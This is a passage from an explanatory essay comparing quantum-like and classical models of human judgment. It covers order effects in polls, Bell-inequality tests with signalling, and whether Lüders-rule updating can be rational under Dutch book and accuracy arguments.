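| Case | Effect | Classical rival | Quantum-like model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewel theft | Suspicion of an unlikely thief jumps | Bayes's rule | Fitted afterwards | Bayes's rule fails, unless reading the claim already counts as evidence; the quantum-like model misses the ratings of the claim |
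| Mock jurors | The side heard last has more influence | Two belief-adjustment models | Fitted; a later experiment tested a prediction | Beats the averaging form clearly, and the adding form mainly in the later experiment |
| Causes and effects | The cause shown last has more influence | Joint distribution, with and without causal power | Fitted, then checked on other students | Two quantum-like models win, but the best one predicts no order effect |
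| Opinion polls | Answers depend on question order | Joint distribution; later, repeat-choice models | Predicted in advance (QQ equality) | Joint distribution fails; repeat-choice models come close to the equality |
| Faces | More attacks when nobody classifies the face | Markov model with silent classification | Fitted afterwards | This Markov model fails; one with an undecided state fits |
| Prisoner's dilemma | More cooperation with an unknown opponent | Law of total probability | Fitted afterwards | The law fails, but the four-state model can't reach most of the averages either |
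| Plans for a second gamble | People depart from their plans | Shifting reference point | Fitted, with a penalty for flexibility | Quantum-like model favoured |
| Schröder stair | The view depends on earlier figures | Views that earlier figures can't influence | Fitted afterwards | The rival fails; direct influence is enough |
| Necker cube | Blank periods lengthen each view | None | One number fitted | Fits the typical durations but not their distribution |
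| Linda | "Feminist bank teller" beats "bank teller" | Probability theory plus noise | Fitted afterwards | Undecided |
| 2020 election | Ratings of combined events don't add up | Bayesian sampler; a version without interference | Fitted, then tested on unseen judgments | Beats the sampler clearly, its own classical version barely |

Only the QQ equality followed from the theory without adjustable parameters. The classical models that fail most clearly are the joint distribution in the polls and the Markov model of the face task. Both assume that asking a question reveals a person's state of mind without changing it. Tull and Ozawa examine how much of the case for quantum-like models remains if classical models can drop that assumption.

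### Classical models in which answering changes the mind

In a classical instrument, the possible states form a plain list, and a person is in exactly one of them. For each state, the modeller sets the probability of each combination of answer and next state.

Tull and Ozawa call an instrument Bayesian if the next state always equals the old one. The medical test in the first example worked this way, since a positive result tells the doctor something about the patient but makes nobody ill. Let ρ(s) be the share of people in state s, and let A(a | s) and B(b | s) be the probabilities that someone in that state gives answer a to question A and b to question B. Then

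P(a, then b) = Σ ρ(s) × A(a | s) × B(b | s)

where the sum runs over all states. Asking B first only swaps the last two factors, so the order makes no difference. Adding up over the answers to A leaves Σ ρ(s) × B(b | s), the share who would answer b if nobody had asked A, so there is no interference either.

A general classical instrument can move the person to a new state. Tull and Ozawa give an example with two states, "yes" and "no", and no randomness at all:

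| State | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Says yes, stays at "yes" | Says yes, moves to "no" |
| No | Says no, stays at "no" | Says no, moves to "yes" |

Someone who starts at "yes" and is asked A first says yes to both questions. If B comes first, the person says yes to B, moves to "no" and then says no to A. A hungry person answers this way if A is "Are you hungry?" and B is "Would you like this sandwich?"

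The example violates the QQ equality as badly as possible, because everyone gives the same answer to both questions in one order and nobody does in the other. The 12-state model of the Clinton–Gore poll satisfies the equality. Ozawa and Khrennikov wrote it with quantum instruments, but Tull and Ozawa point out that it is also a deterministic classical model. The current state and the question determine the answer and the next state, so only a respondent's starting state is random.

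*Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory* (Khrennikov, Ozawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of neurons by a table of how strongly each one signals to the others. The possible tables form a classical set of states, but measurements that alter the table produce order effects and interference. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira, 2017) found the same order effects with quantum and classical versions of projection, because calculating them doesn't involve quantum interference. *An evidential Markov decision making model* (2017) lets a person remain uncommitted between options and predicts the disjunction effect, which an ordinary Markov model can't.

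### A classical model for any sequence of answers

Tull and Ozawa also prove that essentially any data from questions asked in sequence have a classical Markov model, in which each question moves the person at random to a new state and the new state determines the answer. The only condition is that earlier answers must not depend on which questions come later.

The proof uses the person's history of questions and answers as the state. Everyone starts with an empty history. When a question arrives, the person moves to a longer history that includes the new answer, with a probability equal to

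P(longer history) / P(current history)

Both figures come directly from the data. Multiplying these fractions along a sequence cancels everything except the probability of the full sequence, so the model reproduces the data exactly.

Three states are enough for a classical model of the Clinton–Gore poll: "not asked yet", "just said yes" and "just said no". If the Clinton question comes first, the probability of a yes to Clinton is 53%, and the probability of a yes to Gore is then 92% after a yes and 38% after a no. If the Gore question comes first, the probability of a yes to Gore is 76%, and the probability of a yes to Clinton is then 74% after a yes and 11% after a no.

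No order effect, interference effect or conjunction fallacy in a sequence of answers can rule out every classical model. A violation of the Leggett–Garg inequality cannot either, because Tull and Ozawa show that it excludes only models in which a question leaves the state undisturbed. *Violation of Leggett–Garg Inequality in Perceiving Cup-like Objects and Cognitive Contextuality* (Zhan, Khrennikov and Zhu, 2024) reports a new violation with ambiguous objects, but its data also show that memory of earlier views plays an important role, and a classical model can include such memory.

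*Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments* (Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for people's judgments of their own confidence. It would classify the judgments as "genuinely" non-commutative if the average rating on one question depends on which other question came before it. The paper's own illustration undermines this label, because it meets the criterion with a classical state that questions disturb. It represents a state of mind as a point on a sphere, which each question rotates. The point has a definite position throughout, yet the average rating on one question is 0.39 or 0.89 depending on the question before it.

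The theorem doesn't show that people think in this way. The poll contains six independent numbers, three for each order, and the three-state model has six parameters, so it would have fitted the baseball poll, or random numbers, equally well. It also makes no prediction about a third question. The QQ equality leaves the Lüders rule at most five free numbers to fit the same six, so the rule could have failed to fit the poll, while the classical model could not. Tull and Ozawa concede that their models essentially store the data, and say a quantum-like model would be compelling evidence if it explained a large data set with very few parameters.

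In the face experiment, students attacked narrow faces less often when they were asked to classify the face afterwards. No instrument, classical or quantum, can produce that difference from the same starting state, because a later question cannot change the probability of an earlier answer. This condition assumes that people don't know which questions are coming, and these students may well have known.

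### Comparing only measurements

Tull and Ozawa suggest two ways to continue the argument. One is to restrict both sides to measurements with a standard update, which means Bayesian instruments on the classical side and projectors or POVMs on the quantum side. Most of the literature has made this comparison without saying so. The restricted models need fewer parameters, and each side amounts to a theory of probability instead of a list of transitions. Under this restriction, only the quantum side can produce order effects and interference.

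However, the restriction also limits the quantum models. They can't produce both order effects and repeated answers, and they don't form a closed theory, because two incompatible measurements in a row generally can't be described as a single measurement with its standard update.

The restriction also decides the result in advance, because the standard quantum update disturbs the state and the standard classical one doesn't. A psychologist who believes answering a question changes people's minds has no reason to accept a classical theory without disturbance as the only alternative. Tull and Ozawa therefore suggest looking for a theory of classical measurement that includes disturbance. One candidate is the physicist Robert Spekkens's toy theory, in which a system always has a definite state, but an observer can never fully know that state and disturbs it by measuring.

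### Joint decisions and Bell inequalities

The other approach is to study two questions answered together. The classical models above succeed because the first answer changes the state that produces the second. In a parallel model, the mental state has two parts and each question affects only one of them, so neither answer can influence the other. The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that classical models of this form obey an inequality that quantum models can violate.

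*Spin and Wind Directions I* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the inequality with an experiment in which people picked the best example of "two different wind directions". They chose the first direction from one of two menus, either north or south, or east or west. They chose the second from either northeast or southwest, or southeast or northwest. Two choices match if both are the first option on their menus or both are the second.

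Suppose that everyone has a settled choice from each menu, whatever the other menu offers. Take someone whose choices from north/south and southeast/northwest match. Then at least one of the other three pairings must match as well. If none did, going from north/south to northeast/southwest, on to east/west and on to southeast/northwest would switch options three times, and three switches between two options end on the other one. The share of matches for the first pairing therefore can't exceed the other three shares combined. The results were:

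| First menu | Second menu | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| North or south | Southeast or northwest | 82% |
| North or south | Northeast or southwest | 20% |
| East or west | Northeast or southwest | 20% |
| East or west | Southeast or northwest | 18% |

The last three shares add up to 58%, so the data violate the inequality by 24 percentage points. A quantum parallel model can violate it by up to about 41 points, a limit that Boris Tsirelson derived.

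The trouble is that the menus influenced each other. People picked northeast 38% of the time when the other menu was north or south, but 55% when it was east or west. In any parallel model, classical or quantum, the choice from one menu has the same probabilities whatever the other menu is. Physicists call this condition no-signalling. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2014), in *Generalizing Bell-type and Leggett-Garg-type Inequalities to Systems with Signaling*, stress that the usual inequalities no longer apply once there is any signalling, however slight. Their modified test, the one applied to the Schröder stair, requires the violation to exceed the total change in the shares. Here those changes add up to 34 points, more than the 24. (This calculation uses the published shares and is not in either paper.)

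Tull and Ozawa report the same failure in the other well-known examples. Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues asked people to judge combinations such as "the animal acts", where the animal might be a horse or a bear and the act growling or whinnying (*Entanglement in Cognition violating Bell Inequalities Beyond Cirel'son's Bound*, 2021). Peter Bruza and colleagues studied how people interpreted the phrase "ring pen", in which each word has two senses, after prompting them with one sense of each word. With one of the prompts for "pen", people adopted the suggested sense 24% or 49% of the time, depending on the prompt for "ring".

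The Brussels group accepts that its animal data violate the no-signalling conditions but denies that this matters. *Quantum entanglement in physical and cognitive systems* (2019) distinguishes the origin of a correlation from its use to send signals. *Turing Video-based Cognitive Tests to Handle Entangled Concepts* (2024) adds that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the absence of signalling, and cites a 2014 example in which concepts satisfy them and still violate Bell's inequality. In *Development of a Thermodynamics of Human Cognition and Human Culture* (2022), the group explains the animal data by entangled measurements, which act on both concepts at once instead of on each separately.

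Entangled measurements are a sensible way to describe people who look for a pair that goes well together. But if a quantum model may use one measurement on both parts, a classical model may too. Tull and Ozawa show that a trivial classical model then fits any results by giving each pair of answers its observed probability. Allowing such measurements also makes the quantum account less testable, since the 2021 paper constructs quantum models even for violations beyond Tsirelson's limit.

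Satisfying the no-signalling conditions would not settle which classical models are ruled out either. In one of the experiments from *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, participants chose a two-course meal for Alice, who wants one high-calorie dish and one low-calorie dish. The researchers gave each participant two of the three courses (starter, main and dessert), and the participant chose the high-calorie or low-calorie option for each. Three courses can't all differ when there are only two kinds of dish, so no fixed set of preferences fits all three pairings. The results met Dzhafarov and Kujala's criterion for contextuality.

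Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, reply that people could choose the first dish at random and then take the opposite for the second. Each course is then high-calorie half of the time in every pairing, although the first choice fully determines the second. Dzhafarov and Kujala's test would miss this influence because it detects only influences that change the averages. Physicists can exclude hidden influences by separating two particles so far that no signal could pass between them in time. Yearsley and Halliwell know of no comparable principle for two judgments in one mind, and suspect that no psychological experiment could rule such influences out.

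Tull and Ozawa tentatively propose showing people a video and asking one question about the sound (either whether it is loud or whether it is far away) and one about the image (either whether it is red or whether it is natural). Sound and image are more likely to be processed separately than two words in a phrase. A violation without signalling would be the strongest evidence yet against classical models, but the objection about hidden influences would still apply.

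### What a fair comparison requires

Without a proof that excludes every classical model, the choice depends on how much each model explains relative to its complexity. Comparing models with equal numbers of parameters is a start, but the form of the classical model matters as much. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (2019) compared models of how people's beliefs change while they watch an ambiguous moving display. The quantum and Markov models had two parameters each. The researchers estimated these parameters in some conditions and used them to predict results in the others. The table shows how much larger the Markov model's error was, so positive figures favour the quantum model. Coherence is the strength of the motion signal.

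| Coherence | Original Markov model | Revised Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 350 | 198 |
| 4% | 306 | 165 |
| 8% | 260 | −26 |
| 16% | 40 | −130 |

The quantum model outperformed the first classical model at every signal level. Revising the classical model once cut the quantum model's total advantage from 956 to 207, and the revised model did better for the two clearer signals. The quantum model kept its lead where the evidence was weakest, which is where a theory of undecided minds should do best.

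Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, guards against fitting the analysis to the results. The violation in the second mock-trial experiment by Waddup and colleagues just missed statistical significance. The researchers had excluded participants who gave inadequate written answers, 38% of those in two of the three conditions and 22% in the other. Slightly different criteria could have moved a result this close to the significance threshold in either direction, so readers need to know that the researchers set the criteria before collecting data.

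Opinion polls could provide a stronger test than any in the table of cases. Suppose that pollsters asked three yes-no questions in all six orders. The answers would supply 39 independent numbers: three for the first answers, 12 for the second answers given the first, and 24 for the third answers given the first two. Tull and Ozawa's history model would need 39 parameters to reproduce them. A quantum-like model with four real dimensions and a plane for each "yes" would need nine. (Three fix the belief state and four fix each plane, which makes 15, but rotating everything together changes no probability and removes six.)

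A repeat-choice model could also manage with nine. It would need seven for the shares of people holding each of the eight combinations of opinions, and two for the chance of repeating the previous answer after a yes and after a no. Researchers could estimate both models from the first two answers, publish the predictions, and then compare them with the 24 numbers for the third. (These counts are calculations and do not come from Tull and Ozawa.)

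## Whether revising beliefs this way can be rational

A rule can describe people's reasoning accurately and still be a poor way to reason. Philosophers and economists defend Bayes's rule with arguments about betting, planning and accuracy. These arguments all depend on the assumption that learning one fact does not change the others, and quantum updating drops that assumption.

### The case for Bayes's rule

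The betting argument treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.26 should consider $26 a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and the argument assumes that no rational person would accept one. Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *The rational status of quantum cognition*, list the conditions that a person's prices must meet to rule out a Dutch book. One condition applies to a ticket that pays out if E and H are both true, refunds the purchase price if E is false, and otherwise pays nothing. Its price, as a share of the payout, must equal P(H and E) / P(E).

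The doctor in the medical example gives "ill and positive" a probability of 0.08 and "positive" a probability of 0.26. A $100 ticket on illness that is refundable after a negative test should therefore cost about $31. Suppose the doctor thinks $50 is fair. A bookmaker can then offer three deals at the doctor's own prices:

- The doctor buys the refundable ticket for $50.
- The doctor sells, for $8, a ticket that pays $100 if the patient is ill and tests positive.
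- The doctor buys, for $13, a ticket that pays $50 if the test is positive.

| Outcome | Refundable ticket | Ticket sold | Ticket on the test | Doctor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | +$50 | −$92 | +$37 | −$5 |
| Healthy, positive | −$50 | +$8 | +$37 | −$5 |
| Negative | $0 | +$8 | −$13 | −$5 |

These tickets are all traded before the test, so the argument does not yet apply to updating. But if the doctor plans to assign the illness a 50% probability after a positive test, the bookmaker can leave out the refundable ticket, wait for the result, and sell the doctor an ordinary ticket on illness for $50 if the test is positive. The totals are the same. The doctor is safe from a bookmaker who knows the plan only if the plan is to move to 31%, as Bayes's rule requires.

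Economists rely more on dynamic consistency, the requirement that people carry out the plans they made before the evidence arrived. Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical(quantum) uncertainty*, call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating and credit the proof to Paolo Ghirardato. When planning for a positive test, the doctor weighs 80 ill patients against 180 healthy ones, which makes the chance of illness about 31%. If the doctor put that chance at 50% once the result came in, the doctor might treat a patient the plan would have left untreated.

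The accuracy argument penalises a probability for its distance from the truth, for instance by the squared difference, and needs no bets or plans of action. If the doctor reports x for everyone who tests positive, the average penalty under the doctor's own prior is (80/260)(1 − x)² + (180/260)x², which is smallest when x is 80/260. Meehan and Steeger's *An accuracy-based approach to quantum conditionalization* cites two general results. Greaves and Wallace showed in 2006 that Bayes's rule has the best expected accuracy of any updating plan. Briggs and Pettigrew showed in 2020 that for any strategy that departs from it, some alternative is more accurate however the facts turn out.

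### The premise that quantum updating rejects

The bets in the table all depend on whether the patient is ill, on the assumption that neither the test nor the betting changes that. Danilov and colleagues find this assumption in a 1970 textbook by Peter Fishburn, which requires that "the act he selects has no effect on the state that obtains", and they drop it. In a quantum-like model, answering one question can change the answer to another, so no single list of possible facts covers both questions.

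Pothos and colleagues point out that dropping the assumption is sometimes correct. A physicist who measures the vertical spin of an electron prepared as "up" will never find "down". If the physicist measures the horizontal spin first, that measurement changes the electron's state, and the chance of finding "right" and then "down" is one quarter. A bettor should therefore pay up to $25 for a bet that returns $100 on "right" and then "down", but nothing for the same bet on "down" without the horizontal measurement.

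They then prove that quantum probabilities satisfy every condition of the Dutch book theorem if all the bets concern questions asked in the same order. For the refundable ticket, the Lüders rule gives the probability of "E, then H" divided by the probability of E, which is the safe price. The proof works across different orders only if the same words in a different context count as a different question.

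In the Linda example, whether a person faces a certain loss depends on whether "bank teller" means the same thing in both tickets. The two-dimensional model prices a ticket paying $100 on "feminist and bank teller" at $9.30 and one on "bank teller" at $2.40. Someone who buys the first and sells the second pays a net $6.90. If one fact about Linda's job settles both tickets, the first can never pay without the second, so the person loses at least $6.90. If "bank teller" means something different when it follows "feminist", the first ticket can pay $100 alone, and the loss is no longer certain.

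Pothos and colleagues tested whether people treat a question asked alone and the same question asked alongside related ones as different questions. They recruited 1,838 people online and divided them into six groups. One group rated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers as a separate question, and another rated it on the same screen as "feminists" and "feminist bank tellers". Ratings were higher on the shared screen (p = 0.043), and two other stories gave similar results. But the effect was tiny. Converted back from the logarithmic scale of the analysis, the typical rating rose from about 9 to about 11. A higher rating also doesn't show that people understood the question differently, since thinking about feminism could change their estimate of the same fact.

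The psychologist Steven Sloman objected that in any world he knew "there is the equivalent of a registry for people", which would settle whether Linda is a bank teller. Pothos and colleagues agree, and classify the Linda judgment as an error in which people treat a question as dependent on context when it isn't. They also accept that a classical reasoner can avoid the Dutch book in the same way, by keeping a separate probability distribution for each context. They claim the quantum version has the advantage of specifying how the contexts are related.

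Proponents also argue that quantum-like reasoning saves effort. Treating questions as incompatible keeps the space used to represent beliefs small and lets a person consider the questions one at a time. This makes quantum-like reasoning a reasonable shortcut for a limited mind, which is a weaker claim than calling it correct.

### Consistent plans in a quantum world

Danilov and colleagues ask what dynamic consistency requires of someone whose uncertainty really is quantum. They define a quantum lottery as a bet on the answer to a question, with a prize for each answer, and propose five axioms for preferences among such lotteries. Four closely resemble the usual axioms for classical bets. Under the fifth, dividing an answer into narrower ones with the same prize doesn't change the lottery's value. In a space of three or more dimensions, a person who obeys all five values each lottery at Tr(AD).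 D is the density matrix for the person's beliefs, and A is the sum of the projectors for the answers, each multiplied by the utility of its prize.

Let P be the projector for some evidence. The matrix PAP represents a lottery that pays like A if the evidence holds and is worth nothing otherwise. Before the evidence arrives, the value of this restricted lottery is Tr(PAPD), which equals Tr(A × PDP) because moving a factor from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace. If a person ranks the lotteries after the evidence as they ranked the restricted versions before it, their new beliefs must therefore be PDP, rescaled to have trace 1, which is the Lüders rule. Conversely, a person who updates by the Lüders rule will rank the lotteries this way.

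The Lüders rule thus plays the same role for quantum lotteries that Bayes's rule plays for ordinary ones, but the theorem doesn't establish which kind of lottery a person faces.

Consistency also fails in another way. Suppose a person is certain of one answer to a question, and lottery A pays $100 for that answer while lottery B pays $100 for the opposite one. The person then answers an incompatible question whose axes lie at 45 degrees to those of the first. Whatever they answer, A and B are now each worth $50 to them. They knew in advance that they would end up indifferent, yet they preferred A. Knowing only that somebody had asked the second question, without hearing the answer, would have had the same effect.

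This violates a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Danilov and colleagues reply that the principle loses its appeal when the question changes the situation. They prove that it still holds if the question is compatible with the lottery or with the person's beliefs. In the published version (2018), they use an example of persuasion to show how the principle can fail.

### Who stole the jewels

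The reply works for electrons but not for a case like the one in the theft experiments. There, the thief took the jewels before the detective heard any evidence, and no question can change who did it.

Suppose the detective is certain of Chad's guilt and pays $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if he did it. A bookmaker asks the detective an incompatible question, and either answer lowers the probability of Chad's guilt to 50%. The bookmaker then buys the ticket back for $50. A detective who expected the question would have offered only $50 for the ticket and avoided the loss, but would have doubted Chad's guilt merely because a question was coming.

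Hearing evidence in different orders causes a similar problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which side speaks first and the detective, like the average mock juror after two strong cases, puts the probability of guilt at 54% if the prosecution spoke first and 69% if it spoke last. The detective can avoid a Dutch book by quoting a separate price for each order, but those prices treat the coin toss as evidence about the theft.

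The accuracy argument shows the cost. If the suspect is guilty, the squared penalties are 0.46² and 0.31², which average 0.154. A detective who always answered 61.5%, halfway between the two figures, would get 0.148. If the suspect is innocent, the averages are 0.384 and 0.378. The fixed answer is better by 0.0056 either way. At least one of the original answers must be wrong for the evidence, and the detective can improve on the pair without knowing which. (These calculations are not from the papers.)

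Danilov and colleagues argue that "the world that matters to decision-making is the perceived world", and that the physicians who reached different conclusions about a urinary infection combined two incompatible perspectives on the patient. This may explain why the physicians disagreed, but whether the patient has an infection doesn't depend on which results her doctor read first.

A better reply is to concede the point about the theft and defend the habit instead. The penalty of 0.0056 is only about 2% of the 0.237 that even a perfectly calibrated detective would average on cases where 61.5% of the suspects are guilty. An increase that small might be acceptable if the habit reduces mental work. However, it does so only when the pieces of evidence interact, because with independent evidence Bayes's rule requires keeping track of only one number, the odds.

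The strongest reply is that for some questions, asking changes the facts. Pothos and colleagues describe a baby, Eve, who sleeps on her front 90% of the time. Her parents bet on her position at 10 pm and 11 pm, but checking on her wakes her and she moves. If she turns onto her back half the time after a check (an illustrative figure), the probability of "front at 10, back at 11" is 0.45, while the probability of "back at 11" without an earlier check is only 0.10. The parents would then be right to pay more for a bet on the combination than for a bet on "back at 11" alone.

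Many questions about people's own minds may be more like Eve's case than the theft. There is no record of whether a woman is happy or whether a player wants a second gamble, and thinking about one question may change the answer to another. A person whose attitudes depend on question order need not be wrong about anything. But Eve's case only justifies taking the disturbance into account, and a classical model can do that too. The Lüders rule is right only if the disturbance follows that rule.

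### Other quantum versions of Bayes's rule

Physicists must also revise beliefs about things that change when measured, and they have proposed several analogues of Bayes's rule. An invented example shows how three of them differ. A source emits particles that are all in the same state, but the physicist doesn't know which. State 1 always gives "up", while state 2, an equal superposition with a plus sign, gives "up" half of the time. The two states are equally likely, so the first particle has a 0.75 chance of giving "up". The measured result is "up". In the table, E is the projector for "up", ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the density matrices of the two states, p₁ and p₂ are their prior probabilities, and ρ is their average.

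| Rule | What it estimates | Formula | Chance of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüders | The measured particle, after the measurement | EρE / Tr(EρE) | 1.00 |
| Bayesian mean estimation | The state before the measurement | [p₁Tr(Eρ₁)ρ₁ + p₂Tr(Eρ₂)ρ₂] / Tr(Eρ) | 0.83 |
| Retrodiction | The state before the measurement | √ρ E √ρ / Tr(Eρ) | 0.95 |

Bayesian mean estimation applies ordinary Bayes's rule to the two candidate states. The result "up" raises the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, so the next particle gives "up" with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.83. Experimenters use the rule to work out what their equipment produces. Retrodiction can be applied to the same question, but it uses only the average state, not the two states it came from, and here it is overconfident.

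Centre for Quantum Technologies' *Probability theorem gets quantum makeover after 250 years* (2025) reports a fourth rule, by Ge Bai, Francesco Buscemi and Valerio Scarani. Bayes's rule changes a joint distribution as little as possible to fit the new fact. *Quantum Bayes' rule and Petz transpose map from the minimum change principle* (2024) applies the same idea to quantum processes. The rule infers a process's input from its output by choosing the reverse process closest to the forward one, as measured by fidelity, a standard gauge of how similar two quantum states are. In many cases this reverse process is the Petz map, a formula from the 1980s that may be useful for correcting errors in quantum computers. *Unifying quantum measurement constructions via a relative-entropy minimum change principle* (2026) continues this work with a different measure of change.

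Other derivations have different starting points. De Vos and de Cooman (2025), in *Conditioning through indifference in quantum mechanics*, derive a generalised Lüders rule from the bets that a coherent person would accept on measurements. Liu (2023), in *A Quantum Bayes' Rule and Related Inference*, uses quantum instruments to construct a rule that includes the classical Bayes' rule as a special case.

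Meehan and Steeger extend the accuracy argument to this setting. They imagine a physicist who measures only one of two particles in the same unknown state, and they update the estimate of the pair with a generalised Lüders rule. This single update gives the Lüders rule for the measured particle and Bayesian mean estimation for the untouched one. It has the best expected accuracy, and no alternative is more accurate in every case. To show that it is the only such update, they must assume that the physicist's probabilities for the results obey the Born rule. Retrodiction does worse, because in some cases an alternative is more accurate whatever the true state and the result.

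For a measurement that only reports its result, the Petz map gives the retrodiction formula, so the minimum-change rule can recommend an update that Meehan and Steeger reject. The minimum-change rule is meant to keep the change to a whole process small, whereas their approach is meant to bring the estimate close to the true state.

Meehan and Steeger assume that each particle has an objective quantum state and that measurement in effect collapses it. Their argument doesn't apply to the detective, whose beliefs are about a thief, not a quantum state. It would apply to a pollster estimating a respondent's state of mind, if answering changes respondents in the way the Lüders rule describes.

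### Choosing evidence that agrees with you

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence that supports what one already believes. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, argue that it can be the best strategy for someone choosing between sources. Their example is a reader who wants to know whether energy prices will rise and can choose among newspapers with different leanings. They represent the two hypotheses and the newspapers' leanings as angles. A newspaper at angle θ reports "rise" with probability cos²(½(θ − θₖ)), where θₖ is the angle of the true hypothesis.

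When the angles for the hypotheses are 45 degrees apart, as in the paper's example, the formulas imply that a reader with no opinion should pick a neutral newspaper, which reports "rise" 69% of the time if prices will rise and 31% of the time if they won't. If it reports "rise", the reader's belief that prices will rise moves to 69%. The best second newspaper favors the reader's view, reporting "rise" 95% of the time if prices will rise and 67% of the time even if they won't. Another "rise" lifts the belief only to 76%, but a "fall" from this newspaper is so surprising that the belief drops to 24%.

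Because 76% and 24% are equally far from one half, the reader needs to remember only the latest report and the number of newspapers read. The chance of backing the wrong hypothesis falls from 31% after one newspaper to 5% after ten and 1% after twenty. Brody and colleagues compare this with rereading one barely informative source, whose error rate falls very slowly. A fairer comparison is with a reader who always chooses the neutral newspaper, whose error rate would be about 11% after ten issues and 4% after twenty (these figures are not from the paper). The biased choice still has a lower error rate, but by a smaller margin.

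The paper presents the incompatibility of the newspapers as the key ingredient. But in these calculations, a newspaper's chance of reporting "rise" depends only on whether prices will rise, not on what the reader has read before. The reader updates by Bayes's rule throughout, so a classical reader with access to the same newspapers would do equally well.

The argument assumes that no newspaper deliberately deceives, and Brody and colleagues warn that the strategy can backfire when one does. It also justifies only the choice of source. A reader who picks a friendly newspaper and then dismisses its bad news loses the benefit, which comes from being willing to lower their confidence from 69% to 24% after a single report.
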